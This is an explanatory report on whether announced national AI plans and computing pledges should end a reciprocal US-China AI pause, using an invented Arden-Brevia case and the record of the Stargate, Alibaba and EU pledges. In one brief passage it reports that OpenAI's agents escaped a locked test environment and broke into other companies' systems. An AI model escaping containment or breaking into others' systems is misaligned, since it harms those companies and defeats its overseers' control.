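# Announced AI plans and investment pledges as grounds for ending a reciprocal pause

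## What is a reciprocal AI pause, and how could a rival's announcement end it?

In a reciprocal pause, two rivals stop developing more capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each keeps to the halt only while the other does. The rivals could be companies, but the harder case is two states, in practice the United States and China. The halt mainly covers training, the weeks or months of computation on large numbers of specialised chips that produce a new model. Unless they agreed otherwise, the two sides could normally still run existing models, buy chips, build power stations and publish plans.

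As of December 2026, no reciprocal pause exists between the American and Chinese governments or among the leading AI companies. Some of those companies have begun asking for rules on how a pause would start and stop. Any such rules will have to address whether one side may restart because a rival that has broken no terms so far announces that it intends to do something large, such as carry out a national AI plan or build a computing project worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

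Whether a rival's announcement can end a reciprocal pause depends on the trigger, meaning the conduct by one side that, under the terms of the pause, frees the other to restart. (Much of the 2026 discussion uses "trigger" for whatever starts a pause.) Not every pause needs a trigger in this sense. In *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for AI companies, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers are notified and pause related work too. They resume only on certain conditions, after someone has analysed the danger and put precautions in place. A reciprocal pause can end on safety grounds too, but it can also end because of what the other side does.

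### Why each side makes its restraint conditional

A state that pauses alone takes a large risk for little benefit. In June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made a similar argument about companies. According to The Irish Times (2026), it thought that a pause by a single developer would be easier to arrange but would mostly change who leads, and that a badly coordinated slowdown could make the world less safe if less cautious developers carried on.

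The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, applied it to laboratories and countries alike. Suppose each state ranks the outcomes like this: best, we develop and they stop; next, both stop; then, both develop; worst, we stop and they develop. Developing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both develop, although both would have preferred that both stop. (A state that expects advanced AI to escape everyone's control may well put "both stop" first. Its problem is milder, since it only needs to be confident that the rival has really stopped.)

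A conditional promise changes the incentive to break a pause because each rival decides again every month whether to keep to it. A side that restarts keeps its lead only until the other responds. If it gains *g* for each month without a response and loses *L* in total from the collapse of the pause, it benefits only when the response takes longer than *L*/*g* months. Nobody knows either number, but to deter a breach, the response must come fast enough to remove most of the gain, and the rival must know beforehand which conduct will trigger it. A state that restarts at unpredictable moments, such as after an alarming speech, gives its rival much less reason to comply.

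Governments already fulfil promises in stages in other areas, such as trade. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports a remark by Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, that the Chinese have learned to fulfil their side of a promise step by step in trade with Washington. Because trade concessions come in instalments, either side can withhold the next one. A lead in AI may be much harder to reverse once a rival has it, so the choice of what triggers an end to the pause matters more.

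### From a statement to a finished model

Between an intention and a new AI capability lies a chain of steps, and the parties could place a trigger at any of them.

| Link | What has happened by then | What a trigger here might be |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A government or company has declared what it means to do | The rival publishes a plan to train a more capable model |
| Budget | A legislature or a board has set money aside | The rival funds such a model |
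| Contracts | A buyer has ordered chips, power and buildings | The rival orders more chips than an agreed number |
| Construction | Crews are putting up data centres | Inspectors find a new site above an agreed size |
| Training | The computation is running | A training run passes an agreed amount of computation |
| Finished model | The more capable model exists | Tests show a model better than any from before the pause |

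As a rival moves from announcing plans to carrying them out, the evidence gets better, because a half-built data centre is more expensive to fake than an announcement. But the response window, the time left in which restarting can still counter the breach, gets shorter.

A trigger does not have to be a breach. If the pause forbids only training, a side that has begun construction has not violated it. The parties could still agree that construction by one side frees the other to restart, but this would let a side end the pause even though its rival had fully complied. The most extreme case is a trigger at the first link, where the rival has only announced a plan. Parties who dislike that result could widen the ban so that large chip orders or new sites count as violations, but this would make the agreement much more intrusive.

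The order of the links is also less fixed than it looks in the table. During a pause, the chips that trained the last generation of models run existing models or stand idle. A government that decided to cheat could put them back to training without a new budget or building. This would be a faster route to a more capable model than building new data centres, and it may never be announced. A trigger based on announcements would therefore probably catch open rivals more often than secretive ones.

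The kind of statement the rival has made also matters. A national plan sets a country's aims, often for research, industry, schools and defence, and usually comes before the budget. Much of what it promises could go ahead under a pause. An investment pledge names a sum of money or an amount of computing capacity. It remains ambiguous however closely it is read, because the same data centre can train a new model or run an old one for millions of users. A roadmap is a company's published list of capabilities it aims to reach, with dates. Of the three, it comes nearest to describing what a pause forbids. But in a pause between states the company is not a party, and its government may be able to stop it. If the roadmap's dates fall after the pause is due to lapse, it is also compatible with keeping the pause to its last day.

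### An announcement in month ten

In an invented case, two states, Arden and Brevia, have both stopped training more capable models. In the tenth month of the pause, Brevia's finance minister announces a $400 billion computing project, with the first data halls to open in two years. Inspectors report no forbidden training, but Arden's intelligence service cannot say what the halls are for. Arden's cabinet has to decide whether to resume training.

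Suppose Arden ends the pause, but Brevia wanted the halls only to run existing models in its hospitals and ministries. Arden has then ended a pause that Brevia would have kept, an error called a false alarm. Arden was responding to a speech, but Brevia now faces an actual training run, and it restarts its own training within weeks.

Suppose instead that Arden waits, and that Brevia did mean to break out. In month thirteen Brevia begins training in data centres it already owns, while everyone is watching the new building site. Arden finds out in month nineteen, when the new model is already helping to design its successor. Arden restarts too, but this is a late response because it can no longer restore Arden's position.

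Moving the trigger for ending the pause away from Brevia's finished model and towards its statement makes late responses rarer but false alarms more common. (Arden might also leave under a withdrawal clause, if the agreement has one, without claiming that Brevia did anything.) Everyone can see a late response afterwards, but a false alarm is usually hard to recognise, because Brevia restarts once Arden has, and Arden's ministers can cite this as proof that they were right. Nobody learns what Brevia would have done otherwise. Governments that try to learn from experience will therefore probably worry too much about lateness and too little about false alarms.

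Still, there is good reason to fear restarting late. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to build the next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If a lead helps to produce a bigger lead, being six months behind is worse than it was a few years ago. But a false alarm would also do more harm, because both sides would restart this faster and more dangerous kind of development.

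### The calls for pacing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the idea of a conditional pause spread from campaigners to the AI industry. Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause development. The company said a meaningful pause would need agreement from several well-resourced laboratories and rules on what would start the pause, what would lift it and who would oversee it. Anthropic did not supply those rules, but it planned to study the systems a slowdown would need and to bring governments, researchers and other companies together to discuss them.

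An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the proposal as a collective suspension across several countries, conditional on effective verification, and inferred that it could hardly work without both the United States and China. That is close to a reciprocal pause, but it leaves a large gap, because a rule for lifting a pause once the danger has passed does not settle what happens when one participant appears to be preparing to leave.

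On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. The pause was unilateral and did not depend on what any rival did.

An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed a week later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter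 Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support it, and do not want a pause.

Amodei's essays are more definite, and neither calls for a halt. The September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments that takes the difficulty of verification seriously. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turns to legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". Among other reasons, Amodei thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI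 can be built safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The first reason is an objection to stopping while others continue. A reciprocal pause is meant to meet that objection, and whether it can depends on verification and on the trigger. Pacing would have the same problem, because two rivals who had agreed to go slowly would still have to decide how to interpret an announcement that one of them meant to speed up.

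### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI within the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews quoted both official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, the Trump administration's term for AI, and put the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026".

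Neither the US nor the Chinese account of the two countries' AI dialogue includes a promise to slow down. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the agenda on 10 November as preventing misunderstandings, comparing ways of testing advanced models before release, and keeping human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the arrangement carries no commitment to slow AI development. On the Chinese side, Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed shared AI risk levels, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a place for AI in wider international exchanges.

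*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that public statements do not yet specify who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert. The channel's stated purpose is also narrower than a pause would need, since it is for events, such as a model escaping control. Arden's question to Brevia about the purpose of its computing project concerns an intention, and neither government has said that the channel would carry such questions.

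Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, and he also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged coordination on AI security risks and human control. It mentions neither a military agreement nor a pause. AsiaOne also reported that a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the same day.

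The US and Chinese governments, though on fairly friendly terms, both announced an AI dialogue for November, and outsiders still cannot tell whether it took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, they had still announced no separate date for the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month, and no public report of a separate session appears to have followed by 5 December. Officials may have postponed the session or met quietly, or Washington may count the summit as the dialogue, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance it (ChinaTechNews, in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

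## How much of the computing investment that is announced gets built?

Before deciding anything about Brevia's $400 billion project, Arden's cabinet might ask how often projects of that size get built. The large pledges of 2025 are the best evidence available, but companies and governments made them during a race, when nobody had agreed to stop, and most of the buildings are not due before late 2028.

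An announced total usually combines money that is firmly committed with money that is not. Investors have already paid in some of it, or a legislature has budgeted it. Some is committed under signed contracts, mostly to rent computing over many years. The rest consists of options that a buyer may decline and loans or investments that the project's backers hope to secure later.

The industry measures data centre capacity in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, but some companies count only the power that reaches the computers ("IT power") and others include cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that total power is 20–50% higher than IT power. It also expresses the computing power of different chips in "H100-equivalents", or multiples of the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

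### Stargate

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. It would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) names four equity funders (SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment fund MGX) but gives no figures for their individual contributions or for the project's capacity. The partners were still finalising "definitive agreements".

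The Stargate joint venture itself did very little. An early report, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, said it had signed no contracts, while Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. More than a year after the launch, it had hired no staff and was developing no data centres, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres, but lenders turned it down. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had in practice abandoned the joint venture for separate deals with Oracle and others, and was describing Stargate as an "umbrella" for its computing strategy (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, citing the Financial Times).

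Data centres were still built under the Stargate name. The first is at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined capacity of 618 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates, from the pace of earlier buildings, that the last two were running by 1 November. The full site would then have 824 MW of IT power and the computing power of about a million H100 chips, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

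So roughly 6% of the announced sum had gone into working sites 44% of the way through the four years. This figure understates total spending because it excludes money already spent on unfinished sites. It may also overstate what the pledge achieved, since workers began clearing the land at Abilene in May 2024, almost eight months before the Stargate announcement.

Work has begun at the other sites, but they are still empty. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found activity at all seven American locations, with more than 9 GW of total power planned. It expected five of the six unfinished sites to be complete in the last quarter of 2028, just before the four years run out, so even a short delay would miss the deadline. The site in Milam County, Texas, still had no power online in July (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate Milam*), and the New Mexico site was still under construction in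 September (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*). In Shackelford County, Texas, building was well under way in the autumn, but the state did not approve a large enough gas plant until November. The first permit had covered less than half the power the campus needs (Thomas, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, 2026).

Epoch AI's figures for Abilene and Milam both work out at $26–27 billion per gigawatt of total power, including chips. At that price, finishing all seven sites would cost around $250 billion, or half the amount pledged. The other half would have to come from later projects, such as the 10 GW campus that OpenAI leased from SoftBank's energy subsidiary in August 2026 (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

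OpenAI has meanwhile changed how it measures progress. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, describes the company's original commitment as "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029 and reports that it has already passed that mark. About 0.2 GW of IT power was running at Abilene that month. The figures can both be right, because capacity counts as secured once a lease is signed, even if nothing has been built on the site. A rival that took "10 GW" to mean computers in operation would have been wrong by a factor of about fifty.

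Some of the plans that OpenAI dropped went ahead under other companies. OpenAI withdrew from a planned expansion of Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site. Microsoft also took over the lease on a site that OpenAI had planned to use at Narvik in Norway. A British project went on hold instead. In a pause between states, the main concern is how much computing a country ends up with, and a company can break its pledge without lowering that total much.

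### OpenAI's wider commitments

Fortune (2025) reported that by late 2025 OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of energy and computing, against expected revenue of $20 billion that year. The commitments included $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle, and at least 10 GW of systems from the chipmaker Nvidia. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to OpenAI that Nvidia's promise to invest $100 billion in OpenAI would largely fund the Nvidia purchase. Much of the Oracle contract pays for Stargate sites, so adding Stargate's $500 billion to the $1.4 trillion counts some of those sites twice.

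In February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to one unnamed person quoted by Ghaffary (2026) in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. That looks like a cut of more than half from the earlier $1.4 trillion total, although that total had no such end date. A company presentation from July put spending on computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026–2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the July category may be broader than the February one, so part of the 43% rise could reflect the broader definition.

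OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments at the end of March 2026, most of them long-term deals to rent data centres and chips. Its own capital spending that quarter was $46 million (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* (2026), citing The Information). Other companies therefore do nearly all the building and much of the borrowing. OpenAI's suppliers had about $96 billion of debt in November 2025, according to Fortune, citing the Financial Times. If OpenAI could not pay, those suppliers would still own the chips and could rent them to someone else.

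OpenAI's funding is less certain than its purchase contracts. It raised $110 billion in early 2026, about a sixth of its purchase commitments. Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment, which was only a letter of intent, became a $30 billion shareholding (Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026)). In October OpenAI cut the target for a further funding round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares (Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026)). Most of the remaining money has to come from revenue, which OpenAI expects to grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

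### Alibaba and the European Union

On 24 February 2025 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, made a smaller and simpler pledge, to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That was more than it had spent in the previous decade. That November it reported about 120 billion yuan of such spending over the latest four quarters. At that rate it would spend about 360 billion yuan in three years, close to what it pledged, though the four quarters began before the announcement. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, suggested that 380 billion yuan might prove too low.

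Alibaba could pay for much of its investment out of an existing business, so it depended less on persuading lenders. That probably explains more of the difference from Stargate than anything specific to China does. Spending is also a weaker measure of what gets built than the number of computers running, but outsiders know much less about that number. Epoch AI estimates that one Alibaba site, at Zhangbei, had about 66,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, roughly half of what one Abilene building holds.

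The European pledge was the least firm. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI in Paris on 11 February 2025 to "mobilise" €200 billion. Private investors and companies had said they would put in €150 billion of this, for European AI of all kinds, including start-ups and software. The EU was to add €50 billion, with the first public money coming from existing programmes. Only €20 billion of the total was for large computing sites, the "AI gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

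By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in hosting a gigafactory. The EU still had to amend the regulation that governs its supercomputers, which it did in January 2026, and it had not chosen a site by then. The first building at Abilene, with about half as many chips as a gigafactory would have, took about sixteen months from land clearing to operation, so a gigafactory on a new site is very unlikely to be running by December 2026.

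| Pledge | Headline | Money raised or budgeted | Signed | Options and hopes | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate (January 2025) | $500 billion in four years | No public total; partners finance each site | Leases and cloud contracts, including much of Oracle's $300 billion | Sites that OpenAI is still evaluating | 824 MW of IT power, $31.2 billion (November 2026, partly estimated) |
| OpenAI's wider commitments | $1.4 trillion (2025); $600 billion by 2030 (February 2026); $856 billion for 2026–2030 (July 2026) | $110 billion in early 2026 | About $665 billion (March 2026) | Later funding rounds and a tenfold rise in revenue | No public total |
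| Alibaba (February 2025) | 380 billion yuan in three years | Largely the company's own income | No public total | Spending above 380 billion yuan | About 120 billion yuan in the four quarters to September 2025 |
| InvestAI (February 2025) | €200 billion | Part of the €50 billion public share, from existing programmes | No gigafactory contract by January 2026 | €150 billion of private intentions | No gigafactory by January 2026 |

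No single discount fits all four cases. A rival that assumed 10% of every announced investment would get built would have been about right for Stargate so far and badly wrong for Alibaba. Who pays seems to predict how much gets built better than the size of the announced sum does, though four cases are too few to prove it.

### Counting announced and working capacity

Calculating a proper base rate would require tracking every announced data centre until it opened or was cancelled. Epoch AI's database is the most detailed public one, but it mainly counts existing sites. In November 2026 it covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total power. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites then covered held 44% of the world's AI computing.

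Epoch AI's researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases. They then study satellite pictures, permits and company disclosures, and estimate power partly from the cooling equipment they can see (Epoch AI's *Methodology*). This works well for large buildings, but less well for deciding whether a finished building is switched on, so inspectors enforcing a pause would need to see inside. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that four buildings at Abilene were running, with 600 MW of total power. Oracle then disclosed that 200 MW was operational, which fitted only two buildings, and Epoch AI halved its figure.

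The database allows a rough comparison of plans with results only for Stargate. Of the roughly 9 GW planned at its seven sites, about 3% was working in April 2026 and about an eighth in November. For the industry as a whole, the available figures give only a sense of scale. Suppliers had outlined about 30 GW for OpenAI alone, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment*. That is about 1.5 times the total power of all 99 sites.

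Stargate, the most famous pledge, did not produce the largest data centre, so a ranking of American projects by the sums announced in early 2025 would have put the wrong site first. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that a competitor's site passed 1 GW in March 2026, when it had five times Stargate's capacity. By November, Stargate's Abilene site ranked third by IT power in Epoch AI's database, behind Colossus 2 in Memphis and an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses.

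It is probably harder for outsiders to tell how much gets built in China. Much of what they know about the Abilene site comes from Texas permits, regulatory filings and Oracle's calls with investors, while a Chinese site may offer little beyond satellite images. Under a pause between the two countries, China could therefore check American announcements against actual construction more easily than the United States could check Chinese ones.

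### Why headline sums run high

The people who announce these sums mostly have domestic audiences in mind. Stargate launched on the second day of the Trump administration, and S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) treated the timing as an attempt to profit from the political publicity. A president can share the credit for $500 billion of investment on the day it is announced, and a company that has pleased the president may hope for help with energy, land and regulation. Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge, and Stargate* described the early work on Stargate as less about construction than about aligning partners and shaping a public story. When critics doubted the project, OpenAI and its partners announced five more sites at a media event in Texas in September 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

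A very large order also helps a chipmaker or cloud company justify its own expansion to shareholders, and it gives the buyer a better claim on scarce chips. When the supplier invests in the buyer, as Nvidia did, the same dollars can appear once as an investment and again as a purchase.

Developers also have reason to pursue more sites than they need and drop the slow ones, because permits and power connections take a long time to get and any one of them may fall through. Texas, for example, stopped approving gas plants for data centres for two months in 2026, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits. A rival that adds up every site under discussion will count some projects two or three times.

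Investors reward ambitious plans when money is easy to raise, but prefer restraint when it is scarce. OpenAI gave investors its lower figure in February 2026, when many people doubted that it could pay for its plans. Its higher figure appeared in a presentation prepared for a computing deal. Two figures are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a company adjusting the amount to suit its audience.

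Scaling back does harm a company's standing. Some of OpenAI's partners felt "let down and misled", one person told the Financial Times, and another partner preferred Microsoft as the more creditworthy tenant. Kanishka Narayan, a British minister, said that only OpenAI's financing had changed since it made its promise to Britain, although the company had cited regulation and energy costs. This harm comes a year or more after the company is praised for its announcement, and so far it has not stopped OpenAI from signing larger leases.

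A pause would change these incentives in ways that are hard to predict. Investors who are paying for the next generation of models would probably spend less if nobody could train one, so a smaller share of private pledges would be fulfilled. But a government that wanted the capacity for strategic reasons might finish the data centers itself.

### What a finished data centre proves

Even if Brevia builds everything it announced, Arden cannot tell whether the data centers will train models or serve customers. OpenAI says its own computing does both. At the Texas event, the company said that all the planned sites together would still not meet demand for ChatGPT. That was partly a sales pitch, but a company that expects its revenue to grow tenfold in four years needs far more capacity just to serve its customers.

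Training a leading model also takes much less computing capacity than the announced sums suggest. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene and released it by late April 2026, when only two of the site's eight buildings were running. Those two buildings had cost about $7.8 billion, less than 2% of the $500 billion Stargate pledge. A rival that waited for even a tenth of the pledge to be turned into working computers would have missed the training run.

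Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms, rather than more hardware, have driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also reported that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computation its models used.

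It is possible to work out roughly what 10^26 operations means in buildings. Epoch AI rates the whole of Abilene at 2.02 × 10^21 operations per second, using the fast, low-precision arithmetic that AI chips offer. Training runs never reach the rated speed, so assume a third of it:

10^26 ÷ (2.02 × 10^21 ÷ 3) ≈ 149,000 seconds, or about 41 hours.

The two buildings running in April 2026 could complete a training run of this size in about a week. Alibaba's Zhangbei site, as it stood in September 2025, would take about four weeks, if its chips can work together on one run. Higher-precision arithmetic would roughly double these times, and the preliminary experiments behind a model also take a lot of computing. Even so, both countries already have enough hardware for such a run.

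There are two reasons not to dismiss the buildings altogether. First, Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, and a side with ten times the computers can run more of them. Second, Kaplan's figures describe one company's models in one year. When Epoch AI introduced its database, it estimated that if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, the full planned capacity of the Milam site. If the most capable models again need runs of that size, a completed site will be good evidence of who can train them.

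Brevia's data halls would therefore matter to Arden mainly because, after a breach, Brevia could use them to train several models at once and run many more copies of each, including copies that do AI research. Arden would have reason to want the pause to limit such capacity or to allow inspectors inside the halls.

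## How well do national AI plans and company roadmaps predict what follows?

Arden can use satellite pictures and permits to estimate what Brevia could train, but its cabinet would probably turn to national plans and company roadmaps to judge what Brevia intends to train. Governments and companies in the United States and China have published several of these, and a few are old enough to compare with what happened.

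### The Chinese plans

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, for some Chinese technologies to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also called for a core AI industry of at least 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

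The State Council made the Ministry of Science and Technology responsible for carrying out the plan through a special office and asked for yearly assessments. The section on resources named no sum and told officials to make full use of "existing finances" and draw in private capital. The industry ministry then issued its own action plan for 2018–2020, which included some concrete measures of progress, according to DigiChina's *Translation*.

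According to Chinese state media, the country's AI industry had passed 700 billion yuan by 2024, so China reached the 2025 size target early. That is weaker evidence for the plan than it looks, partly because officials decide which companies count as AI companies, and partly because the industry was already growing before the plan existed. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

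The plan was a poor guide to the technology itself. For 2020 the State Council hoped for progress in big data intelligence, "cross-medium" intelligence, swarm intelligence, hybrid human-machine intelligence and autonomous systems. The list did not include large language models, which became the centre of the rivalry a few years later. An American official who studied the plan in 2017 would have learned that China meant to put a lot of effort into AI, but very little about which kinds of AI that effort would go into.

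The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council (2025) issued in August, is mostly about the use of AI. It aims for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It doesn't specify whether these are percentages of people, firms or devices, so China could probably find a way to count both targets as achieved. It also promises more fiscal support but gives no sum. A follow-up for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a little more specific and calls for deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in factories.

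The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, covers the whole economy until 2030, and a few of its chapters deal with AI. The verbs in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, show that China commits to some projects more firmly than others. China "will accelerate" the development of its national computing hubs, but it will only conduct feasibility studies on ultra-large computing clusters, which might be used to train a leading model. Yet seven months earlier, in AI Plus, the State Council had called for faster breakthroughs and engineering work on the technology for such clusters.

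The same plan includes "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", with no date, budget or named institution. A box about brain science contains a second, easily missed reference: China is to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The general AI passage also covers industry-specific models and better testing, and another chapter includes plans for a system to manage AI risks from development to retirement. A worried reader who overlooked this context could treat either phrase as a declared race to human-level AI.

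### The American plans

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", but the federal government's job is to create conditions in which private companies can build them. The rest is largely a list of "recommended policy actions", most of which name a lead agency but few of which give a date or dollar amount. Agencies are to revise regulations, fund research on how AI models work internally and hold meetings on testing at least twice a year. Intelligence agencies and others are also to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security, which bears directly on a pause.

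The Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, is closer to an order. President Trump signed it on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Energy Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computers, and 270 days to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of a shared AI platform on at least one challenge. Funding was less certain because the order was subject to congressional appropriations.

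The 270 days ended on 21 August 2026. On 24 June, NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, announced a test flight vehicle that it had developed with AI and called it the first tangible demonstration of the platform. One vehicle is not quite a working platform for a scientific challenge. Still, the department had something to show two months before the deadline, unlike most of those who made pledges in 2025.

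The funding is harder to track. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described contributions from more than 15 agencies, including research awards, datasets and facilities, and reported 278 selected projects. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gave a first-year total of 297 projects. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reported $159 million in awards that month for second-phase projects, about 3% of the amount announced in July. The rest may be in earlier awards, at other agencies or still to come.

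Some of the $5 billion may also be existing funding under a new label. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, who leads the mission, rejected reports that the department was diverting other research funds to it. The mission's largest aim, doubling American scientific productivity within a decade, can't be tested until the mid-2030s, and even then people will disagree about how to measure it.

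### Would carrying out these plans break a pause?

Most of what the two governments have planned could go ahead during a pause. China could reach 90% adoption with the models it already has, since spreading AI through hospitals and factories mainly takes those models, devices and staff training. The American plan's work on regulation, testing and skills needs no new frontier model. Much of Genesis also involves using AI models. CDO Magazine reports that scientists will reach frontier models through a "Model Access Gateway" on the platform.

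A few passages would be a problem. The Genesis order calls for training "scientific foundation models", large models that learn from data in a field such as chemistry or biology. A pause that limited the computation in any single training run would probably allow most of them, while a ban on all more capable AI might not. Some of the projects involve designing nuclear and conventional weapons, and Brevia might object to those even if the pause didn't cover them. In China's plans, the 2017 megaproject on basic AI theory, the AI Plus section on stronger models and the search for routes to general AI could all involve forbidden training, or only laboratory research.

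A pause that froze an American lead would satisfy the American aim of having the most powerful systems. It would make China's 2030 aim of reaching the leading level hard to achieve, because China would start the pause behind and nobody would be allowed to train anything better. Chinese plans would therefore look more like an intention to break out of the pause than American ones, even if both governments were equally willing to keep it.

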